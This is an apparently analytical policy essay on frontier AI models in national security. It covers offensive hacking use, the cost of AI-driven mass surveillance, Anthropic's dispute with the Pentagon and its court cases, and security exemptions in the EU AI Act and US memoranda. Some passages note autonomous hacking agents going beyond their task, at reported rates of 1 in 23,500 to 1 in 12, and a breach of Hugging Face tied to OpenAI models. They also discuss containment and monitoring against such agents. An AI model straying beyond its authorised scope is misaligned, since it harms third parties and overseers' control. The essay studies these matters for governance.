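OpenAI's Sam Altman questioned the premise in April, when he called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". OpenAI has since restricted GPT-6 Astra's strongest hacking functions, so he evidently accepts that some models need restricting. His criticism still has some merit, because if Mythos Preview was only a few months ahead of its competitors, as the results for GPT-5.5 suggest, the restriction gave defenders only a few months to prepare.

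### The argument from rival states

Supporters defend offensive use, which the Pentagon's Katherine Sutton included in her appeal to Congress, by citing a different benefit. In its strongest form, their argument is that China and Russia will use the best models they can get whatever the NSA does. American restraint would then prevent very little harm, and the United States would lose intelligence about countries that might attack it.

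The first step is plausible. Some of the leading open models are Chinese, and nothing stops Chinese intelligence services from running them without filters. TechRadar reports that after Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic, a senior Trump administration official suggested that the Chinese were potentially not far behind. This was speculation, and public evidence that a rival service has anything as strong as Mythos is lacking. The closer rivals are to matching Mythos, the more urgent the NSA's need for it, but the smaller the advantage it provides.

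The claim that restraint would change nothing is harder to defend. The NSA was reportedly using Mythos to examine the networks of China and other countries, and those countries now have a stronger reason to steal American models and spend more on their own. They could also learn from and reuse any American attack code they catch. Critics therefore worry that using the models for attacks speeds up the rivalry that supporters cite to justify it.

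Some people building these models already think development is moving too fast. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that its speed "is quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe", as Mills reports, and Altman praised a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits. Governments that see the best model as a weapon will be reluctant to agree to them. In the supporters' defence, the companies were racing each other long before the NSA had Mythos. Nobody has measured how much the agency's use adds to the pace, but it may well be little.

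Outsiders have almost no way to judge the value of the intelligence. Good information about a rival can prevent a war, for instance by showing that the rival isn't preparing an attack. But nobody has publicly described anything that the NSA learned with the help of Mythos, so supporters are asking people to trust that the benefit exists and is large.

Deterrence is a weaker reason. A threat deters only if the other side knows about it, and the NSA won't confirm that it uses Mythos offensively, though leaks to newspapers may have partly made the threat known. The agency also can't prove that a particular attack would work without revealing the flaw it exploits, which the target would then fix. The NSA can deter attacks more reliably by making American networks harder to attack, which requires only defensive work.

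The argument from rival states also makes unsanctioned actions look more dangerous, because each mistake does more harm when the rivalry is more tense. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and it found out four days later only because OpenAI told it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying that he saw "no malicious intent". If an AI agent run by the NSA strayed from a Chinese ministry's network into a hospital or a power company, the NSA might be unwilling to admit what had happened, and Beijing would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

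### When the argument works

The argument that fewer, vetted users make a dangerous model acceptable is strongest when most of the danger is misuse by strangers and no filtered version would be safe enough to sell. Mythos Preview arguably met both conditions in April, but it met the second less clearly after Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June. An exception based on this argument should have an end date, or at least a review whenever a developer starts selling a comparable model or publishes its weights.

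Background checks on staff aren't enough to keep misuse low. The agency's most damaging possible uses must be rare or limited enough to keep its average misuse below the hundredfold threshold in the example. If the agency orders such a use, someone who isn't carrying out the order must be able to stop it. To guard against theft, the agency should either use the model on the developer's servers or keep its own copy at least as secure as the developer's.

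AISI's lessons from its own incident are a good starting point for autonomous runs. It plans to control network access tightly, monitor runs live, and limit in advance what a model could do if it went beyond its task. AISI also says good containment shouldn't depend on the model's good behavior. The NSA can do most of this when it scans its own systems, because it decides what the model can reach. If it also uses the results to fix those systems, the exception is easy to defend.

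An attack on a foreign network is a much harder case. The agency can restrict where the model starts, but it doesn't control the target network and may not know what is connected to it. A person could approve every step, but that would give up much of the speed that makes the model attractive. Otherwise, the agency would need good evidence of how often the model goes out of bounds under those conditions, but the public figures range from 1 in 23,500 runs to 1 in 12.

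## Surveillance at home and the limits a developer can set

An agency can do a lot of harm with a capable model without breaking into anything. Government offices already hold tax returns, visa files, police reports and intercepted messages, and they can often lawfully buy more from data brokers, which sell records such as phone location histories. Agencies have never had enough staff to look closely at most of this material, which has protected people nobody had a particular reason to investigate.

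A model that reads well makes up for much of the shortage of people to read the records. A keyword search finds only the words somebody thought to look for, but a model can read a rambling police report or a group chat full of slang and judge whether the writer helped to organise a protest. It can also link records, for example by matching a phone that spends every night at one address in a purchased data set to the same address in a visa file. It can then write a one-page summary of what the agency has on the phone's owner.

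### A million records

If an agency has a million records and an analyst needs five minutes to read each one, reading them all takes about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for 46 people. At $50 an hour, that costs about $4.2 million.

If a model needs ten seconds per record and the agency runs 1,000 copies at once, the job takes under three hours. If each record is 3,000 tokens long and each summary 200, it costs about $100,000 at the April price of Mythos Preview. All of these inputs except the price are assumptions, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. A model that was ten times slower and ten times more expensive would still finish in a little over a day, for about a quarter of what the analysts cost.

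The low cost also means that fewer people have to agree. A year's work for 46 people needs a budget that a manager has to defend, and one of the 46 may object or talk to a journalist. A single official could order the same work from a model, then order it again a week later with a different question.

A fast model can still flag the wrong people. Suppose the agency wants 100 of the million people, and the model spots 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The agency would get a list with 90 correct names and about 10,000 wrong ones. Checking the list by hand would take about 840 hours, which a careful agency could manage, but a careless one might just put everyone on the list under closer watch.

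The same methods can find tax fraud or a missing child, so it would be unreasonable to object to all of them. The harder problem is that legislators wrote many of the rules on government data before anyone could examine a whole population's records. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this argument to the Pentagon in private emails, writing that "AI fundamentally changes what is possible with surveillance on Americans".

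### Anthropic's two refusals

Those emails became public through a lawsuit, and much of the detail about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, since March 2025. By January 2026, Claude Gov's terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision.

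The Pentagon doesn't seem to have regarded these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million. The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow the department and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude ("all lawful purposes" in other accounts).

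Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. It thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal decisions. Its concern about surveillance was technical as well as legal, because it worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Judge Rita Lin,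 who heard the case in California, later pointed out that the threat to use the Act treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the threat to designate it a supply-chain risk treated it as a danger.

Amodei announced on 26 February that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

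### Two laws and two courts

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it had no technical means of doing this. The government then stopped relying on the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might slip something harmful into a future version.

The Pentagon had based the designation on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a national security system. She found no evidence that Anthropic would do so, and concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it in public. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own rules,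 which assign the risk assessment to its intelligence chief. Michael had written it instead, while he was negotiating the contract.

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of lawsuits, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon gets AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one.

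The law in the Washington case is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the majority required only a reasonable concern about risk, not bad intentions. The judges accepted as evidence for such a concern that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had reportedly told the Pentagon a possible operation would break its terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this law, too, required malice.

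Lin examined what seem to be the same two incidents and found little cause for concern. In the first, the researchers worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive questioned how a military operation used Claude but took no further action, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Lin's account of the facts is more convincing, but it doesn't settle the Washington case, because an appeals court that asks only whether a fear was reasonable will accept much weaker evidence.

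According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority also thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. The government could say the same about any developer, since they all train their models and release new versions.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed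 rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are limited evidence for a forecast. No decision on the petition had become public by early December.

For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude under one law but not the other, and it needs only one. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was still calling the company a supply-chain risk on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a news story about the interview, quotes him as complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The court record contains only the two narrower limits, so Michael was either exaggerating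 or talking about different terms.

Michael treats Mythos as a separate matter. He told CNBC in May that its ability to find and patch security flaws made it "a separate national security moment" for the whole government. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the government's talks with Anthropic about Mythos, reasoning that officials who feared sabotage would be unlikely to want the same company's most powerful hacking model.

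### The terms OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon around the time the department broke with Anthropic. On paper, its limits are stricter than those that got Anthropic banned. In principles published in July and quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its defence contracts allow no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no "high-stakes automated decisions".

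It is unclear why the Pentagon would accept from OpenAI what it refused from Anthropic. Amodei explained it to his staff by calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", but he was angry at the time and OpenAI is his main competitor. Perhaps OpenAI's bans cover only things that the Pentagon already considers illegal, which would make them compatible with a clause that permits every lawful use. The difference could also be in who decides borderline cases. Or the terms may have mattered less than the public quarrel, which is roughly what Lin concluded. OpenAI's summary of its principles is not enough to decide between these explanations without the wording of the contracts.

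Less is known about Google and xAI, whose models the Pentagon has also agreed to use on its classified systems. Hegseth had ordered that all such contracts include the "any lawful use" clause, and he told Anthropic that his other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Both companies presumably accepted the clause, though they may have negotiated qualifications that the public hasn't seen, as OpenAI apparently did.

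### Whether a supplier should have a say

The Pentagon's case, which doesn't depend on its conduct in February, is that voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Amodei. If the company that makes the army's trucks insisted on approving their destinations, most people would think it had overstepped, even if they disliked the war. A supplier with different politics might one day refuse work that Anthropic's admirers consider essential.

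Michael says that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic presumably meant this as flexibility, but to a commander it sounds like having to wait on the phone during an attack. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses.

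But declining to sell something is different from governing. Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one, and Lin stressed that the department was free to do so. This argument gets weaker as one developer pulls ahead of the rest. If Mythos were as irreplaceable as some NSA officials claimed in August, Anthropic's refusal would come close to the veto that Hegseth complained about.

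The word "lawful" also restricts agencies less than it seems to. Government lawyers usually make the first judgment about what is lawful, sometimes in secret, and a court may not review it for years. When a law doesn't address something because it used to be impossible, "lawful" includes things that no legislature ever considered. The Pentagon can answer that Congress should fix this, and Congress would indeed do it better than a company. The disagreement is about what should happen until Congress acts. The Pentagon's clause lets an agency go ahead in the meantime, while Anthropic's limits require it to do without Claude.

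Neither principle justifies the ban Hegseth announced in February on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic. The Pentagon and Anthropic can each refuse the other's terms, but the ban goes well beyond choosing another supplier. Seventeen former security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, told the appeals court that developers would learn from such a penalty not to have safeguards at all. "No company can make good on this commitment" to safe development, they wrote, if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports.

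### What a developer can enforce on a classified network

Much of this argument concerns limits that Anthropic has almost no way to enforce. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company has no part in the deployment after it hands Claude Gov to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. Lin called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit".

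If an agency broke the terms, the company therefore probably wouldn't notice, though it might hear about it from a newspaper or a contractor. It could then complain, sue, or refuse to supply the next model. Threatening to withhold the next model has some force, because developers can't patch a model like ordinary software and have to train a replacement. But the agency would keep the copy it already had. The government also used Anthropic's control over new versions as evidence that the company was a risk.

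Training is the only safeguard that stays with the model wherever it runs. If Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse to build files on thousands of Americans, the model would tend to refuse even on a network that Anthropic can't see. But training is a crude safeguard, since an agency can split the job into harmless-looking pieces, and a model often can't tell from a list of names whether the people on it are American. Trained refusals also alarm the customer. The trouble at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from this kind of refusal, or from the commercial filters around the model, and the appeals court counted it against Anthropic.

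An intelligence agency can lose access to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, as the NSA's red teams did with Mythos in June. Agencies also have reason to avoid using such models for their most sensitive questions, because the questions can reveal whom they are watching.

The engineers whom Anthropic reportedly placed inside the NSA could add at least a little to what the company knows. Someone who adapts a model for a particular task learns what the task is and can refuse to help. But the engineers can see only the projects that the agency shows them. Engineers with security clearances also generally can't tell uncleared managers about secret work, so what half a dozen people see may never reach those who enforce the contract. Working inside the NSA also wouldn't let them shut off a model that the agency runs. Their presence seems to be in tension with the court's finding that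 Anthropic merely supplies the model, though that finding was about Claude Gov at the Pentagon and the engineers reportedly worked with Mythos.

### What the limits leave out for foreigners

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protects only Americans. Its terms for the Pentagon expressly allowed foreign intelligence work, so the ban would not stop an agency from running the million-record search on the population of Brazil or Germany. The obvious charge is that Anthropic calls mass surveillance a violation of fundamental rights but sells a tool for it when the people being watched live abroad.

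The usual reply is that a government has more power over its own people. The NSA can't arrest a Brazilian in São Paulo, audit her taxes or take away her vote, while American agencies could do much of this to an American based on a file. Intelligence services also exist to watch other countries, and most governments do it. Anthropic's stated aim of defending democracy fits this reasoning, since domestic surveillance can help a government stay in power illegitimately.

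That is a good reason to worry more about surveillance at home, but not to ignore it abroad. A foreigner's file can be used when she reaches a border, or shared with her own government through an intelligence partnership. Anthropic's technical worry applies regardless of nationality, because a model that collects more than its user intended will do so with German records too. The charge doesn't extend to the limit on weapons, because most of the people an American autonomous weapon might kill would be foreigners.

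### Exclusive access and the concentration of power

Both refusals come from a fear that AI could let a government act without its people's cooperation. In a January 2026 essay, which the California court quotes, Amodei called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". The two limits cover watching a population and using force against it, which used to require many analysts and soldiers, who could leak or refuse to shoot. If models do both jobs, a small group at the top needs few other people to carry out its orders.

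Exclusive access increases the risk of domestic surveillance because newspapers, opposition parties and civil liberties groups fall behind when only the state has the best model. With the same models, they could go through government records, test official claims and protect their own communications. Mythos Preview's main advantage was in hacking, so the state's lead in reading documents was probably small or nonexistent, and anyone can now buy a model capable of reading them. The worry applies more to the unreleased models that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI described in November.

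Defenders of state access argue that democratic control already deals with this danger, because elected officials answer to voters, Congress controls the money, and judges can stop the executive. The dispute with Anthropic partly supports this, since a judge ruled against an order from the president. Leaving the strongest models with companies also carries a risk, because their executives answer mainly to shareholders. OpenAI takes a middle position, saying that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone", and that it supports legislation on the riskiest uses.

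Democratic control works much less well on what nobody outside the executive can see. Anthropic could sue over its designation because Trump and Hegseth announced it on social media. A person whose name came up in a secret search would probably never learn of it, so she couldn't sue or vote on it. Surveillance can also weaken the control that is supposed to restrain it, for instance by helping officials find a reporter's source or map an opposition campaign. The reply from democracy is therefore convincing only if an outsider with the power to object can find out how an agency uses its models. Claude Gov's monitor already scores prompts for risk, and if the agencies keep those scores, a judge or an inspector could start by reviewing them.

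## How the law exempts security agencies

A contract that allows "any lawful use" leaves the law as the only limit on what an agency may do with a model. But laws on AI often contain a national security exemption. Such a law regulates a product or a purpose, for example by requiring tests of software that scores loan applicants, and a clause on its scope exempts national security from the law's other provisions.

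An agency outside a statute's scope has no conditions to meet under that statute, whereas a legal permission can still impose conditions. For example, a law that lets the police search a house with a warrant requires officers to get a judge's approval and stay within it. Constitutions, human rights treaties and surveillance laws still bind an exempt agency.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), the European Union's main law on AI, bans a few uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. For high-risk uses, it places duties on the companies that supply a system and the organisations that use it, including public authorities.

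Under the third paragraph of Article 2, the EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that a company sells or an organisation uses "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This holds for any kind of organisation, so a private contractor working for an intelligence service is as exempt as the service itself. The exemption also covers results from abroad. If the NSA ran Mythos on its own computers and sent a report to a German intelligence service, the Act would not apply as long as the Germans used the report only for national security.

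The European Commission's original proposal exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes, as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) explains. National governments then secured an exemption for national security too.

The word "exclusively" limits the exemption somewhat. Under *Recital 24*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the EU AI Act, a system sold for both national security and police work has to comply with the Act. So does a system built for spies if someone later uses it for policing, even temporarily. But a spy agency can modify a civilian product and use it without any duties under the Act.

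### One tool, three buyers

Suppose a developer uses its own general-purpose model to build a tool that reads financial records and messages and gives each person a score. A bank uses it to decide who gets a loan, a police force uses it to pick out suspects in a fraud investigation, and an intelligence service uses it to look for people working for a foreign power.

| Buyer | Buyer's duties under the Act | Developer's duties for the tool |
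|---|---|---|
| Bank | Assess the effect on people's rights, have trained staff supervise the tool, keep logs, tell applicants about it | Manage risks, test and document the tool before selling it |
| Police force | Similar duties, plus registering the use in a restricted part of an EU database; no predicting crimes from personality traits alone | Same as for the bank |
| Intelligence service | None | None for a version made only for national security |

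Most of the duties on the bank and the police don't apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk uses of this kind to December 2027. The ban on predicting crimes from personality traits already applies.

If a developer sells an intelligence service the same tool it sells its other customers, the tool has to meet the Act's standards, so the service gets a tested product. If the developer makes a special version for the service, the Act requires no tests of it. Agencies are especially likely to want a special version when they need fewer safeguards, so the most dangerous products can be the ones most likely to be exempt.

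The developer must also write technical documentation for the underlying model and inform companies that build on it, according to the list of annexes published by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency. Developers of the most capable models must also test for and reduce large-scale risks. A developer that sells its model to the public in the EU still has these duties if it also sells the model to a spy agency.

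The law is less clear on a model sold only to an intelligence service. The national security exemption mentions "AI systems" but not models, while the scientific research exemption in the same article mentions both. A lawyer could therefore argue that the duties covering models still apply. The government would probably reply that the same paragraph separately protects member states' powers over national security.

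The Act barely regulates the use of Mythos that interested most of Anthropic's partners. A bank that searches its own software for flaws is generally not using AI in a high-risk way, so it has few duties under the Act whichever model it chooses. The Act relies mainly on the developer to address the risk that a model will help hackers.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The AI treaty of the Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, makes its national security exemption optional. Under Article 3(2), a state "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities that protect its national security interests, but it could still apply the treaty to its intelligence services. Article 3(4) excludes defence from the treaty altogether.

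States may rely on the national security clause only "with the understanding" that they follow international law, including human rights law, and respect their own democratic institutions. According to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe published with the convention, a national security activity that interferes with human rights needs a basis in law, and it must be necessary and proportionate where the relevant human rights treaty requires this. The convention still covers civilian uses of a system that intelligence agencies also use, and it covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake.

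The condition mostly repeats obligations that states already had. If an intelligence service read a German's messages without a legal basis, she could complain under the European Convention on Human Rights even if the AI treaty did not exist. But the exemption removes the treaty's more specific duties on transparency and accountability, which could have helped her find out that her messages had been read.

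### Where the exemption stops

The clearest European limits come from two EU Court of Justice judgments of 6 October 2020, *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*. They concerned British, French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies keep or hand over phone and internet records. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content of the messages. Several governments argued that EU law didn't apply, because the EU treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state.

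The court rejected this argument, holding that a national security purpose isn't enough by itself to put a measure outside EU law. It looked instead at who had to handle the data. EU privacy law covers what a company does when a state orders it to keep or transmit its customers' records. But when an intelligence service collects the records itself, without imposing any duty on a company, EU privacy law generally leaves the matter to national law and human rights treaties.

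In the British case, the court ruled out the indiscriminate transfer of everyone's records to the intelligence agencies. It was more lenient in the French and Belgian cases, where it allowed a state facing a serious threat to national security to order companies to keep everyone's records for a limited time. The threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable, and a court or an independent body must be able to review the order.

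The judges also allowed automated analysis of such records under similar conditions, but required a person to re-examine each match before the authorities act against anyone. In the earlier example of a search that wrongly flags 10,000 people, the authorities could not put everyone on the list under closer watch without first checking the names.

By the same reasoning, EU law would probably apply if a government ordered an AI developer to hand over all its customers' conversations, but probably not if an intelligence service bought a model and ran it on messages the service had intercepted itself. The court's limits therefore protect people much more when the state needs a company's help to get data than when an agency already has it.

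The AI Act's exemption is broader than this because it covers private companies doing national security work. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, a blog post by the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, argues that the exemption conflicts with earlier EU case law and that a future judgment could bring the Act into line with it. That is possible, but in 2020 the court was interpreting privacy laws whose exemptions were worded differently. It might decide that legislators were free to give a new law a narrower scope.

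Even if the exemption survives, it doesn't free contractors from privacy law, which the AI Act leaves intact. In the version on Verfassungsblog, Vogiatzoglou describes data protection law as a possible safety net. That law also excludes national security, but case law limits the exclusion. A contractor that profiles Europeans for an intelligence service may therefore have to justify its use of their personal data even if it has no duties under the AI Act.

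### The American framework of 2024

The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's. The rules for federal agencies' use of AI come mostly from the president and the Office of Management and Budget, so a new president can cancel them without Congress's approval.

A budget office memorandum from April 2025, M-25-21, sets the current rules for civilian agencies. They require an agency to test high-impact AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and give people a way to challenge decisions. But they don't cover AI that is part of a "national security system", which is broadly a computer system that handles intelligence, military command, weapons or classified information. Routine office work such as payroll doesn't count, so even the NSA has some systems under the civilian rules.

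Security agencies had their own AI rules for a while. In October 2024, Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out a policy for AI in national security, and the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) contained the accompanying rules. Every federal use of AI had to come under either this framework or the civilian rules, so the exemption left no gap.

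The framework banned some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, for instance by speaking or protesting. Agencies also could not use AI to infer someone's religion or political identity from biometric data alone, or remove humans from decisions about using nuclear weapons.

Other uses counted as high-impact and needed extra precautions. One was classifying a person as a national security threat when that could affect their freedom or job. Another was deploying malicious software that let AI rewrite code without human oversight, if the software might spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure. An unsupervised Mythos agent in a foreign network could well have met the second description.

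Before a high-impact use, an agency had to weigh the expected benefits against the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. Where feasible, someone who hadn't helped develop the system also had to evaluate it. These duties began in April 2025, 180 days after the framework came out, and by then Trump was president. There is little public evidence of how closely agencies followed them.

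The framework also had large gaps. It banned tracking people "solely" for their speech, which doesn't help much if an official can name a second reason. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a precaution that would get in the way of critical operations for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The yearly list of high-impact uses went to the White House, not the public, though agencies had to publish the number of waivers. Nobody could sue to enforce the framework.

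### What the memorandum of June 2026 changed

On 5 June 2026, three days after his executive order on frontier models, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. It "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". It doesn't name the 2024 framework, but it almost certainly rescinds it too, because the framework was the main guidance associated with Biden's memorandum.

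Trump kept several of Biden's general principles. Agencies must test their AI systems, obey the Constitution and privacy law, and hold commanders and agency heads responsible. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change in the policy, but he doubts that people will trust this administration to carry it out (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

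The memorandum's biggest change for AI companies is in procurement. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially alter a system they depend on without the government's approval. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Waivers are available for up to a year. The memorandum doesn't name Anthropic, but the dispute with the company was clearly part of the background.

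Agencies also had 120 days to change their purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the best models from several suppliers. The stated aim was to close the "capability gap" between what the public and security staff can get. The White House was evidently worried that government employees have worse tools at work than at home, though in the case of Mythos, the NSA had a model that the public could not buy.

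The new memorandum has no equivalent of the detailed bans, the high-impact category or the required precautions. Instead, it briefly states that agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The ban on surveillance adds almost nothing, because unlawful surveillance was already illegal. The memorandum still allows an agency to buy a million people's location records and have a model read them, if the law permits it.

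In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects to this loss of detail and to the memorandum's phrase about the privacy of "American citizens", since constitutional rights protect many non-citizens too. The phrase can't take those rights away, and a separate reference to the Constitution isn't limited to citizens. But an official who reads only the memorandum might conclude that a green card holder's records need less care.

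Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, disagrees and thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. Nguyen is right about the stated goals, but the 2024 framework specified what an agency had to do before using a risky system, and the new memorandum mostly leaves that to later documents.

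The most important of these was a policy on AI in national security systems, due within 90 days, by 3 September. It was supposed to follow the civilian rules as closely as possible, but only "to the extent appropriate". The policy does not seem to have been published. A classified annex was due by the same date, so some of the missing rules may be classified. As far as the public can tell, the civilian rules still exclude national security systems, and no rules as detailed as the 2024 framework cover those systems.

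Exempt systems can still be held to rules that are just as strict. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* requires the same systems to meet cybersecurity standards that "are equivalent to or exceed" those for other federal computers. The government could have set the same minimum for AI but chose not to, perhaps because weak cybersecurity mainly endangers the agency itself, while careless use of AI often harms someone else.

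### The governments' reasons

European governments, unlike American ones, have a legal reason for exempting security agencies, because the EU treaty leaves national security to the member states. The European Commission relied on this in 2025 when it proposed that the EU join the AI convention, according to EU Monitor. This is a good argument for letting member states write the rules, but not for having no rules. The AI Act doesn't require member states to pass their own laws for the uses it excludes.

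Secrecy is a more practical reason for the exemptions, because an agency that had to register every AI system publicly would show its targets what to hide from. But this justifies keeping only some information secret. The 2024 framework included a public list of banned uses and let agencies put sensitive additions in classified annexes. Nobody has shown that publishing the list helped an enemy.

The argument from speed is stronger in an emergency. If hackers are inside a power company's network, an agency can't spend three months assessing a model that might help remove them. The White House complained in June that earlier administrations' "undue bureaucracy" had slowed the use of AI. But a time-limited waiver deals with most emergencies, and the June memorandum itself uses waivers when an agency needs a supplier it would otherwise have to drop.

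Governments also argue that intelligence agencies have their own inspectors, courts and parliamentary committees, so a second set of regulators would duplicate their work. This argument is weaker if those bodies can't tell what a model is doing.

### What critics object to

The AI Act doesn't define national security. The Court of Justice defined it in 2020 as the protection of a state's essential functions and society's fundamental interests against activities such as terrorism. Ordinary crime, even when serious, falls outside that definition. In practice the two are hard to separate. Vogiatzoglou argues that national and public security overlap in official definitions and in the institutions responsible for them. An office that handles both terrorism and drug smuggling can be tempted to describe a tool's purpose in whichever way brings fewer duties.

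A tool genuinely built for national security can also later be used for policing. Suppose the intelligence service in the example lends its scoring tool to the fraud squad. The police then have to make sure it complies with the AI Act, but they may not know how the developer tested it, and the service may refuse to tell them. A defendant would have trouble challenging the score if the tool's existence were secret.

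This is most likely to harm people whom the police already treat worse. *Cop out*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, cites a 2018 study of 12 EU countries that found ethnic disparities in at least some stages of their criminal justice systems. Statewatch warns that AI could give such practices "a veneer of technical objectivity". A tool that bypasses the Act's checks because it started in an intelligence service would be harder to correct.

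Exempt agencies also don't have to let outsiders test their systems. Nguyen notes that the Biden administration sent frontier models to a civilian standards body for voluntary testing, while the June memorandum brings testing inside the security agencies. Testing by the agencies themselves creates the same conflict of interest as the NSA's role in rating frontier models. A second team with no stake in the result could catch mistakes an agency misses, and its members could hold security clearances and publish nothing.

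Nguyen wants Congress to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance and the new testing requirements into its next defence and intelligence bills. That would stop a later president from cancelling them by memorandum.

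## Who checks an intelligence agency's use of AI

Trump's June memorandum leaves the security agencies to test their own AI, so oversight depends largely on who else can examine what they do. In the United States, the agencies' lawyers and inspectors can do this, as can two congressional committees, a secret court, a privacy board and Congress's auditors. All of these existed before AI models could write exploits or read a million files in an afternoon.

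### Lawyers and inspectors general

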